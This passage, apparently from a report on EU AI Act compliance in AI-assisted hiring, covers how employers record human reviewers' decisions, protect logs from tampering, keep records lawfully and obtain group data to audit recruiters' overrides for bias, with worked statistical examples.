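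The wider reading starts from the purposes in Article 12(2). An employer must monitor the hiring tool based on its instructions for use. If those instructions have a recruiter review every recommendation, the employer can't tell whether that review works without knowing what the recruiters decided. Under Article 72, the provider's monitoring must let it evaluate continuing compliance with requirements that include Article 14. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, lists an operator ID among the mandatory log fields, which Article 12 doesn't specify for a hiring tool.

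*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but can't serve as evidence of effective oversight unless it shows whether a person was able to intervene. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. On this view, an employer without reviewer records may comply with the logging rules but be unable to show that its oversight meets Articles 14 and 26.

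The wider reading is persuasive for recording the final decision but much weaker for recording the reviewer's identity. Monitoring requires knowing that someone overrode the tool, but not necessarily who, and Article 12(3)(d) shows that the legislature asked for identities where it wanted them. The reading is weaker still for recording a recruiter's typed reasons, because Article 12 concerns events that the system records automatically.

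Article 86 still gives employers a practical reason to record both decisions and the reasons for them. It entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duties. Mahale also says that the July amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 an employer might argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

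### What AESIA advises

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from the Spanish agency AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took, whether that person is in the loop or on the loop. If the database has a single status field and the recruiter's "invited" overwrites the tool's "reject", auditors can't compare the two to check for overrides.

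In a separate guide to records, AESIA (2025) describes a system that helps decide which employees to promote, which is close to the hiring case. Its sample record includes the time of each action, the user who took it, the candidate's profile, the scores, the assessors' comments, and the decision with its justification. AESIA wants the user's identity recorded for traceability and for "early detection of any discriminatory conduct", so it expects employers to examine reviewers as well as the tool. It also suggests automatic alerts when, for example, candidates of one gender are promoted unusually often.

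The guide advises defining the need, objectives and scope of a record before choosing its fields. This order matters for data protection because an employer that can't say what a field is for will struggle to justify collecting the data.

### The interaction-trace proposal

Logs designed by software engineers tend to record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 proposal, argues that such logs are not enough to conform with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, poor handovers or oversight that nobody exercised, even when no single output looks wrong. It proposes a minimum set of six fields, and the hiring examples below show one way to apply them.

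| Proposed field | What it captures | Hiring example that a system log would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The power to decide passing from one party to another | A recruiter goes on leave and the tool's rejections start taking effect without review |
| Declared versus observed role | What the system is supposed to do, and what it does in practice | The manual calls the score advisory, but recruiters open no file that scores below 40 |
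| Oversight checkpoints | Points at which a person should review, and whether anyone did | A batch of rejections goes out with the review step skipped |
| Repair episodes | Someone noticing a mistake or misunderstanding and correcting it | A recruiter corrects a misread job title and asks for a new score |
| Grounding signals | Signs that the person and the system are working from the same facts | The recruiter opens the page of the CV on which the recommendation relies |
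| Final decision ownership | Who answers for the result | A manager reverses the recruiter's invitation, and the file still carries the recruiter's name |

The proposal's claim about conformity depends on the wider reading of Article 12, so an employer should not treat these fields as legal requirements. The supporting evidence is also limited to an invented hiring workflow and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. These examples illustrate how the fields would work but don't show that employers who use them find more problems. Some fields also need human interpretation. Software can record that a recruiter opened a page, but a person has to infer the "observed role" from many decisions.

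The most useful idea for an audit is the difference between declared and observed roles. This difference is directly relevant to whether a decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and auditors cannot detect it from any single entry in a system log.

### A record for the hiring case

The invented record below combines AESIA's advice with the parts of the interaction-trace proposal that software can capture. The applicant wants a warehouse job that requires a forklift licence. The recruiter opens the file at 10:14:05. It belongs to the random sample of files that reviewers judge before seeing the recommendation.

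| Field | Entry | Question for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, warehouse operative | Which other decisions are comparable? |
| Model version | Screening model 4.2, cut-off score 50 | Did decisions change after an update? |
| Recommendation | Reject, score 38, "no forklift licence found" | What would have happened without a reviewer? |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 7, name and photo hidden, full CV opened, recommendation visible from 10:17:22 | Could the reviewer have noticed the error, or guessed the applicant's group? |
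| First judgement | Interview, 10:17:20 | Did the recommendation change the reviewer's mind? |
| Final decision | Interview, 10:18:40 | Did the reviewer override the tool, and did that help or harm the applicant? |
| Reason code | Misread document | Do reviewers apply the same grounds to every group? |
| Free text | "Licence is on page 2 under its Polish name" | Does the file bear out the reason? |
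| Time spent | Open for 4 min 35 s, active for 4 min 10 s | Was there time to read the file? |
| Reviewer | R-17 | Does this reviewer's pattern differ from colleagues' patterns? |
| Escalation | None | Did a manager or second reviewer change the result? |
| Later outcome | Interviewed 14 March 2028, offered the job | How did the people whom reviewers advanced turn out? |

The system should store the recommendation exactly as the recruiter saw it. Rerunning the file a year later may give a different answer, because the provider may have retrained the tool. In their checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask whether the timestamp, model version and stage of processing are enough to reconstruct each event, and whether the log identifies any outside components. If the tool is built on another company's language model, the entry should therefore name that model and its version too.

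The reviewer's first judgement, made before seeing the recommendation, distinguishes agreement from deference. Suppose two recruiters each confirm 95 of 100 recommended rejections. In those 95 cases, one recruiter had first chosen "reject" 93 times and the other only 60 times. One therefore changed their mind twice and the other 35 times, but their records would look identical if the first judgements were left out.

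The record should show when reviewers agreed with the tool as well as when they overrode it. If the system stores only overrides, an auditor might count 30 in favour of men and 15 in favour of women but couldn't tell how many chances reviewers had to override in favour of each group. The record should also include applications that nobody reviewed, marked as such.

Later outcomes exist only for people who advanced, so the outcome field can reveal mistaken invitations but rarely mistaken rejections. The record deliberately omits gender and ethnic origin. The case number links it to the separate store that holds such data.

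The entries may start out in different places, with the score in the hiring tool, the recruiter's decision in an applicant database and the manager's reversal in an email. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) addresses this with a field for recording which systems contributed to a decision and how their outputs were combined. At a minimum, an employer needs a case number shared by all the systems. The problem grows with AI agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when a decision is spread across several agents, there may be no single log that contains all of it.

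Some software already captures part of this record. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that stores the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments. Basic logging can also take little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours over two working days. But its logs identified only the client organisation, not the individual who checked a result, and identifying individuals would have required changing how users log in.

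### How a complete record can mislead

A complete record can still give a false picture of the review, especially in the reason field. Recruiters who decide on a hunch can then pick a fitting ground from the list, and the written reason will read the same as one that drove the decision. A reason added after an applicant has complained is even less reliable. The system can't detect a rationalisation, but it can timestamp the reason separately and lock it once the decision takes effect, so that auditors can identify explanations added later. Auditors should also compare a sample of reasons with the files. In the example, they can check whether the licence is on page 2. Identical wording across dozens of files suggests that a reviewer, or a chatbot, is pasting it in.

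If the form opens with "agree" already selected, a reviewer can confirm a decision with one click, and an auditor can't distinguish that from a considered confirmation. The first item in a drop-down list of reasons creates the same problem. The form should start blank, and the order of the reasons should vary between reviewers. If only the reviewers who see "misread document" at the top choose it often, its frequency reflects the form more than the applicants.

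Managers are most likely to misread the time field. Suppose a recruiter opens 20 files in separate tabs at nine o'clock, then spends 31 seconds on each in turn, closing each tab after deciding. The first file was open for 31 seconds and the last for 10 minutes 20 seconds. Although no candidate got more than 31 seconds of attention, the average open time is nearly five and a half minutes, which would satisfy an employer that expects five minutes per file.

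Most of this error goes away if the system records only active time, when the file is in the foreground and the reviewer is scrolling or typing. Active time has a smaller error of its own, because people sit still while they read and can scroll without reading. Short times are therefore better evidence than long ones. A recruiter who spent eight seconds on a four-page CV did not read it, but one who spent ten minutes may not have read it either. If the employer sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait it out without reading, and short times then no longer identify the files that went unread.

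### Making changes to the log detectable

The people with the most reason to alter a record are often those with access to it, such as a manager facing a discrimination claim. Preventing every change is hard, but software can make changes visible.

The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. The system computes each record's fingerprint from its contents together with the fingerprint of the record before it:

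h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(record 3, h₂)

If someone later changes the reason in record 2, the record no longer matches h₂. Replacing h₂ as well breaks the match with h₃, and so on to the end of the chain. Someone who controls the whole database could still recompute every fingerprint from that point on. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a defence for AI agents, in which the system signs each entry with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold. For reviewer records, recruiters, their managers and the database administrator should not have access to the key. An employer can also send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening. If anyone then rewrote earlier records, the chain would no longer match the auditor's copy, which the employer can't change.

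To make deleted records detectable, Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* recommends numbering the entries and marking the end of each sequence. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing, and without an end marker someone could cut off the last few entries unnoticed. The piece also recommends letting outsiders verify the log with software that shares no code with the system that produced it.

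Both pieces are by developers promoting their own tools, and both overstate Article 12 by suggesting that it calls for this kind of proof. Article 12 mentions neither signatures nor tamper detection. The technique is still sound, but a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the entry since the system signed it, so auditors can't use it to confirm that the recruiter gave the real reason.

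Organisational measures help where cryptography would be excessive. AESIA suggests making someone outside the system's development and administration responsible for capturing records, and logging who opens them, when, from where and with what permissions. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes an alert for attempts to tamper with the logging system. A small employer can get much of the benefit by copying the records each night to storage that the hiring team cannot alter. Reviewers should be able to correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry that leaves the original in place.

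Someone also has to be able to find the records. The consultant Abhishek Sharma assessed about a dozen organisations and reported in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies had retention policies, but often lacked proof that those policies covered the AI systems concerned and that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test this in an afternoon by asking for the records of ten decisions from five months ago.

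### How long to keep the record

The six-month minimum for keeping logs can end before an applicant's deadline to sue. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a rejected applicant normally has two months from receiving the rejection to claim compensation in writing, and the Labour Courts Act then allows three months to sue. Suppose the tool screens an application on 1 March and the applicant receives the rejection on 1 June. The applicant can claim until 1 August and, if they claim that day, can sue until 1 November. An employer that deletes its logs after six months would lose the screening record on 1 September, two months before the deadline to sue.

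In France the gap is much wider. The Labour Code gives people five years from when discrimination at work comes to light to claim compensation, and this includes discrimination in recruitment. Countries change these periods, so an employer should check the current rule wherever it hires. Deleting records early can hurt the employer as much as the applicant. Under EU discrimination law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, and the reviewer's record may be its best evidence.

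Keeping everything indefinitely isn't lawful either. The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purposes require, and Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act both make the six-month period subject to data protection law. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse an erasure request if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, which supports keeping the decision record until the claim period ends, with a margin for claims that arrive on the last day. This exception gives much less support to the ten-year retention in Mahale's proposed specification, which matches the period for technical documentation. Mahale acknowledges that this raises a storage-limitation question and leaves it open.

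Different fields can be kept for different periods. An employer might delete reviewers' timings after the yearly audit, keep the recommendation, decision and reason until claims expire, and then keep only totals that identify nobody. AESIA adds that someone must authorise and document each deletion, and that records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until their deletion is authorised.

Deleting a record from a tamper-evident chain would break the chain, so the system should store the records elsewhere and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a record and leave its fingerprint in place, so the chain can still be verified. Short entries are easy to guess and test against a fingerprint, so the system should add a long random value to each record before computing its fingerprint, and delete that value with the record.

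### Reviewers' privacy and the works council

Each record describes both the applicant and the recruiter. It shows how fast the recruiter works, how often they disagree with the tool and whom they favour, which makes it a form of staff monitoring. Replacing the recruiter's name with a code such as "R-17" reduces the privacy risk, but the entry remains personal data under the GDPR as long as someone can link the code to a person. An auditor or data protection officer should therefore hold the key linking codes to names, rather than the recruiter's manager.

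Guidance differs on how far records should identify reviewers. AESIA's example identifies the user for every action. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, the draft international logging standard includes human interventions among the events that trigger logging, but user IDs only "where privacy permits". The company in *Engaged AI Governance* also faced a possible conflict with data privacy if it identified individual overseers. For hiring, a pseudonym is a reasonable compromise, because an auditor has to link each reviewer's decisions but seldom needs the reviewer's name. An employer would struggle to justify collecting keystroke logs or webcam images, because they aren't needed to answer any question in the sample record.

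An applicant who asks for their personal data may well receive the reviewer's free-text reasons. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a recruiter's note on an application is hard to distinguish from those comments. Reviewers should know this before they start. Knowing it may make their notes more guarded, but it also discourages remarks about who would "fit in".

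Workers also have collective rights. Article 26(7), in the European Commission's copy, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It is debatable whether recruiters are "subject to" a tool that scores other people, but it is prudent to treat them as if they were, because their own work is being recorded. Article 2(11), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in its amended context, allows member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and to allow more favourable collective agreements.

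In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A German employer with a works council therefore has to reach an agreement with it, or take the dispute to a conciliation board, before it starts keeping a reviewer record.

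Such an agreement can also make the record more reliable. Recruiters who fear scrutiny of their override rate may stop correcting the tool, a risk also seen in Poland's employment service. The agreement can bar using timings and override rates for pay or ranking, and specify who may link a code to a name and on what grounds. It can also require a minimum number of decisions before anyone examines a single reviewer's pattern, and let reviewers see and comment on their own records first.

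## Obtaining the group data a bias audit needs

To tell whether recruiters override a hiring tool more readily for men than for women, an auditor needs to know each applicant's sex. Checking for bias by ethnicity, religion or disability likewise requires data on those characteristics, which EU law protects much more strictly. An employer that collects none of these data avoids the legal problem but can't find the bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes removing sensitive attributes as ineffective against AI bias. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) states that indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, is hard to detect without knowing people's protected characteristics.

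Gender and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR. To use them, the employer needs a legal ground, such as its legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, and has to inform applicants. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special category data, and Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. An audit by gender and age can therefore start before the employer has decided how to handle the special category data. Nationality isn't special category data either, but it is a poor substitute for ethnic origin, because many people who face ethnic discrimination are citizens of the country they live in.

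### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made a narrow exception to this prohibition. It let providers of high-risk systems process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, to support their duty to examine training, validation and testing data. An employer that only used a hiring tool could not rely on this exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restated this exception in the first paragraph of a new Article 4a and added a second paragraph for deployers of high-risk systems and for both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may process the data where strictly necessary to detect and correct possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer using an AI tool therefore comes under paragraph 2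 whether or not the tool is high-risk. Article 4a already applies, which, according to recital 9, lets providers look for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and Parliament insisted on "strict necessity". Six conditions apply to both providers and deployers.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | How an employer might meet it |
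|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try invented applicants first, and note what they can't reveal |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Keep group data under case codes in a store that the hiring tool can't read |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people with confidentiality obligations | Admit the auditor, exclude recruiters and their managers, and log each access |
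| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Don't send the data to the tool's developer |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date at the start and afterwards keep only totals that identify nobody |
| (f) Reasons, in the GDPR record of processing, why the data were strictly necessary and other data were not enough | Write the reasons before collecting anything |

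These conditions add to the GDPR's own rules, so the employer still needs an ordinary legal ground. Condition (d) makes it difficult to hire an outside auditor. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data on the employer's instructions is not a "third party", but Article 4a refers to "other parties" without defining them, so the contractor might count as one. The safest course is to give outsiders only totals. Under condition (e), an employer that corrects a bias may have to collect the data again to check later whether the bias has returned.

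### Whether Article 4a covers reviewers' decisions

On a narrow reading, Article 4a lets an employer look for bias in an AI system but not in the employer's recruiters. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and courts interpret exceptions to data protection rules strictly. If recruiters work without AI, Article 4a does not let their employer check them for ethnic bias, and it would be odd if buying an AI tool changed that. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) read the exception even more narrowly. Writing about the Commission's proposal, before the final text existed, they concluded that the exception covered only training, validation and testing datasets, not the outputs of a system in use.

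The wide reading relies on differences between the two paragraphs. Paragraph 1 refers to Article 10(2), which concerns datasets. The final text of paragraph 2 has no such reference and stresses cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which are feedback loops. Few employers hold the datasets behind a tool they bought, so a permission limited to datasets would be of little use to the deployers named in paragraph 2. Recital 9 also recognises that deployers' actions can cause bias, and an employer acts through its recruiters.

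The wide reading is more convincing for decisions that recruiters make using the tool's recommendations, especially if those decisions are later used to retrain it. It is much weaker for applications that recruiters handle without the tool, even though an auditor needs some of these for comparison. Because the text doesn't settle the matter, a cautious employer can limit its use of Article 4a to decisions made with the tool and write down why it thinks the article applies. It can also rely on applicants' explicit consent, obtained through an independent body. Explicit consent is a separate exception under the GDPR and depends on neither reading.

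### Four sources of group data

| Source | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants tell the employer | Gender and age | Applicants may feel pressured, or not answer |
| Applicants tell a trusted third party | Ethnicity, religion, health | It takes an independent body and enough volunteers |
| The auditor infers the group from names | Gender | Errors can hide a real gap |
| The auditor invents applicants and assigns their group | Any attribute that a file can signal | Results come from a test, not from real applications |

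#### Asking applicants

An employer can't safely rely on consent given directly to it, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers free consent unlikely where one side has much more power, according to He, Baranowska and colleagues.

Missing answers can also reverse the result of an audit. Suppose recruiters interview 20 of 100 minority applicants (20%) and 60 of 200 others (30%). Everyone later states their ethnicity except 40 of the 80 rejected minority applicants. Among those who answered, the minority interview rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%, so recruiters appear to favour minority applicants. The auditor should at least compare the interview rates of people who answered and people who did not. This comparison requires no group data.

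People are more willing to give such data to some organisations than to others. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe, with 795 responses analysed. Participants rated how acceptable each arrangement was, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Storage by research centres scored 77, by non-profit organisations 73 and by commercial companies 57. Encrypted, anonymised data scored 76, and splitting the data so that no single party held all of it raised this to 86.

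Non-white participants were somewhat more accepting than white participants of basic protection without splitting (80 against 74). This slightly eases the concern that minorities will refuse, but the participants were paid volunteers who had read an explanation of the purpose, and nobody asked them to give data to a real employer's auditor. Participants ranked payment last of seven features when asked directly, yet it had the most influence when they chose between complete arrangements. Paying applicants might raise the response rate but also change who responds.

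#### Inferring the group from names

Kaya and Bogers used first names to infer the gender of Jobindex candidates who had not stated it. They counted how often each name belonged to a man or a woman in about 600,000 self-reports, then gave the other candidates the more common gender for their name. To test the method, they repeatedly hid a tenth of the self-reports and predicted them from the rest. The F1 score was 99.25 out of 100. For each gender, this score combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of people of that gender whom the method identifies correctly. The method produced a label in 94.5% of cases and gave none when the name was blank or absent from the counts.

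Coverage was much lower among people who had not reported their gender. In Kaya and Bogers's breakdown of the CV database, 41.1% of CVs have a self-reported gender, 36.2% have an inferred gender and 22.6% have none, so the method labelled only about 62% of the CVs without a self-report. If rare names are more common among immigrants, the audit will omit a larger share of immigrants. The method also labels everyone as male or female, so non-binary applicants disappear from the results.

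Names are a much poorer guide to ethnicity than to gender. Parents usually choose a first name that fits the child's gender, but people of different ethnic origins often share names, and surnames change through marriage, adoption or a wish to fit in. Kaya and Bogers mention that methods for inferring race may add geographic information. This creates another problem, because neighbourhoods also differ in income and schooling. Inferring ethnicity does not avoid Article 9 either. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation are special category data, and the same reasoning applies to ethnic origin deduced from a surname.

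Misclassification usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose 200 minority applicants have a 20% interview rate and 1,800 others have a 30% rate. A name-based method mislabels 10% of each group:

- The "minority" label goes to 180 minority applicants and 180 others. Of these 360 people, 36 + 54 = 90 get interviews, or 25%.
- The "majority" label goes to 1,620 majority applicants and 20 minority applicants. Of these 1,640 people, 486 + 4 = 490 get interviews, or 29.9%.

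The real gap of 10 percentage points now looks like 4.9. If errors are unrelated to who gets an interview within each group, the general rule is:

observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of people labelled "minority" who belong to the minority, and b is the equivalent share for the majority. In the example, a is only 0.5, because a small error rate in a large group wrongly places many people in the small one. An auditor who knows a and b from a sample of self-reports can divide the measured gap by 0.49 to recover the true gap, but this also doubles the margin of error. At Jobindex's accuracy, and with similar numbers of men and women, the measured gender gap would be only about 1.5% smaller than the true one.

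The rule can fail if recruiters react to applicants' names. An applicant with a recognisably foreign name may face more discrimination than someone of the same origin with a local name. Name-based labels can be useful in that case because they are closer than self-reports to what the recruiter perceived.

#### Inventing applicants

An auditor can avoid using real applicants' data by writing test files and assigning each fictional applicant a group. Pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's group can themselves be used to audit for bias. Article 4a(1)(a) in effect requires an employer to consider this option before it processes special category data.

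Anna Gatzioura, a researcher quoted in WIDE+'s *Reflections from panel debates on multistakeholder collaboration to reduce discrimination*, recommends using synthetic data to test a system before launch. She warns that if the original dataset is unrepresentative, the synthetic data will be too. Synthetic data also can't show how many real applicants lost an interview, which is an employer's best reason for needing real data as well.

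### The FINDHR equality monitoring protocol

FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, designed a way to compare groups without letting the employer see who belongs to which. The protocol, which He, Baranowska and colleagues describe, relies on secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method by which organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. It works as follows:

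1. The applicant goes from the recruitment site to a page run by a trusted third party, such as a research centre. A code replaces their name.
2. The applicant may state their ethnicity or another attribute there. The third party turns the answer into a number, or enters a dummy value if the applicant declines.
3. The third party splits the number into two shares. If the answer is 3 and the random number is 5,812, the employer receives 5,815 and the third party keeps −5,812. The third party then deletes the original answer.
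4. The two organisations' computers jointly calculate results for each group from the shares and the employer's hiring data. Neither organisation sees the shares added together.

| Party | What it holds | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Applications, the tool's scores, hiring decisions and one share per applicant | Results for each group, but not who answered or what they said |
| Trusted third party | The other share, and the original answer until it deletes it | Each answer, briefly, but no hiring decisions |
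| Provider of the tool | No individual group data | Discrimination risks that the employer reports |

The results can include each group's share of the applicants, how prominently the tool ranks the group's members, and how often they advance. The calculation accepts any figure the employer holds about a case, so it could also compare favourable and adverse overrides, although He and colleagues did not test this. The consent form would then have to mention that the audit covers recruiters' decisions.

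The Spanish job platform InfoJobs tried the protocol on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. The calculations took about 46 minutes, so the method can handle a large employer's data. But InfoJobs used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to provide, and acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore does not show how many applicants would reveal their ethnicity to an outside body, or who would run and pay for that body.

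The timing of the consent request also matters. He and colleagues argue that asking after applicants know the outcome reduces pressure, although in their technical description applicants are redirected once they have applied. Rejected applicants are less likely to answer if asked late. Because the dummy values hide who declined, an employer has a reasonable case for asking early, provided applicants believe the promise.

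The employer and the third party could recover every answer if they broke the rules and combined their shares. Group results can also reveal a person's answer. If only one applicant got an interview and the dashboard shows a 100% interview rate for disabled respondents, the employer knows that this applicant is disabled. The system should therefore withhold results for small groups, which also stops managers from reading too much into a handful of cases.

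### Keeping group data away from reviewers

An employer that holds group data itself should store it outside the applicant database, under the case codes used in the reviewer's record. The auditor joins the data to that record, runs the comparison and reports only totals. Recruiters should not see an applicant's answer or whether the applicant gave one, since a refusal may also influence them. The tool's developer should have no access either, or the data could end up in the next round of training.

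With this separation, recruiters can still guess someone's background from the CV, but the audit gives them no new information to discriminate with. The separation also helps enforce the limits on re-use. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive data to correct a recruitment bias and later uses them for marketing, which would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. An employer that used audit data to decide whom to interview would face the same objection.

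### Objections to collecting the data

Critics object that an audit creates records that make discrimination easier and that could expose people's health or religion if leaked. Splitting the data and deleting it early reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The objection is decisive for an employer with 40 applicants a year, because the audit would put people at risk and still be too small to detect anything but an enormous gap. Such an employer is better off using test files.

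A second concern is that companies judge for themselves what is strictly necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that providers may make self-serving and inconsistent decisions at the expense of data protection. The EU's data protection bodies partly shared this concern, according to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. They supported the wider legal basis in principle but wanted clear limits on its use for lower-risk systems and a return to the strict necessity test, which they got. A supervisor can check the written reasons required under condition (f), but Article 4a doesn't require anyone to approve them before the employer starts collecting data.

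Employers may worry that an audit will produce evidence against them. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias, but an employer without group data will find it harder to meet its burden of proof if a rejected applicant sues.

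## Auditing reviewers' decisions for bias

To check reviewers for bias, an auditor combines the record of their decisions with data on applicants' groups. The easiest figure to compute is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reversed. This rate can be similar for male and female applicants even when most of the overrides for men help them and half of those for women harm them.

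### How similar override rates can hide bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs and are equally qualified. The tool recommends interviews for 400 men and 320 women, and recruiters review every file.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends interview | 400 | 320 |
| Tool recommends rejection | 600 | 680 |
| Favourable overrides | 60 of 600 (10%) | 34 of 680 (5%) |
| Adverse overrides | 20 of 400 (5%) | 32 of 320 (10%) |
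| All overrides | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |
| Final interviews | 400 + 60 − 20 = 440 | 320 + 34 − 32 = 322 |

Each measure has its own denominator:

- The favourable override rate is the number of rejections that reviewers reversed, divided by all the rejections the tool recommended.
- The adverse override rate is the number of recommended applicants whom reviewers turned down, divided by all the applicants the tool recommended for interview.
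- The selection-rate ratio of women to men is 32% ÷ 40% = 0.80 for the tool alone, and 32.2% ÷ 44% = 0.73 after review.

The recruiters made the outcome less equal, although their total override rates differ by only 1.4 percentage points. To find out whether chance could explain a gap between two rates, an auditor can use a standard test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of cases, and p is the combined rate. If reviewers treated both groups alike, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

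| | Rate for both groups | Gap | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable overrides | 94 of 1,280 (7.3%) | 5 points | 3.4 | 0.06% |
| Adverse overrides | 52 of 720 (7.2%) | 5 points | 2.6 | 1% |
| All overrides | 146 of 2,000 (7.3%) | 1.4 points | 1.2 | 23% |

Both gaps favour men, but they nearly cancel out when favourable and adverse overrides are added together, so an auditor who tested only the total would miss them.

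The fall from 0.80 to 0.73 also understates the recruiters' effect. If they had overridden the tool for women at the same rates as for men, they would have reversed 68 of the women's rejections and turned down 16 of the recommended women. They would then have interviewed 372 women, 50 more than they did, and the ratio would have been 0.85. Even this benchmark is lenient to the recruiters, because the tool rejected more women from an equally qualified group. The rejected women were probably better candidates than the rejected men, so careful recruiters would have reversed more of the women's rejections.

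### Comparing groups at each stage

In a real audit, the auditor makes the same comparison for the tool's recommendation, the recruiter's decision, any change by a manager, the interview, and the offer. The auditor should compare applicants for the same vacancy before combining results. Otherwise, a team that recruits both nurses and electricians may appear biased only because men and women applied for different jobs.

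Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) examined how the Dutch education agency DUO selected students for checks on their grants. DUO paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents, and visited some of them at home to check that they did. A simple risk profile scored every student by type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then went through the list and picked students to check. The audit used national statistics on students' origins to follow the 2014 grant recipients through this process.

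| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36% |
| Picked by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86% |

The profile rated these students high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff picked them for a check 6.2 times as often. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the algorithm had rated the students.

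Algorithm Audit also split the staff's choices by the profile's risk rating, which roughly separates overrides by direction. Among high-risk students in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin, so staff more often spared the Dutch students. Among low-risk students, whom staff could pick despite the rating, the ratio was 1.8. In 2019 the ratios were 3.6 for high-risk students and 4.2 for low-risk students. These splits are approximate, because the published 2014 counts for the risk categories add up to 3,180 selected students rather than 2,810.

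Studies of other public services have found that human discretion can reduce or increase racial disparities. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which examines college advising, cites evidence that staff screening reports of child maltreatment narrowed racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. It also notes that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice in criminal sentencing, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026).

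### Adjusting for qualifications without hiding the bias

The worked example assumes that men and women are equally qualified, but an auditor of real decisions has to check this. If a job requires a forklift licence and more of the rejected men hold one, recruiters may have good reason to reverse more of the men's rejections. Leaving the licence out of the analysis would make fair decisions look biased, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

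The usual remedy is to compare applicants with the same qualifications, either directly or with a regression model. But adjusting for the wrong variable can hide bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

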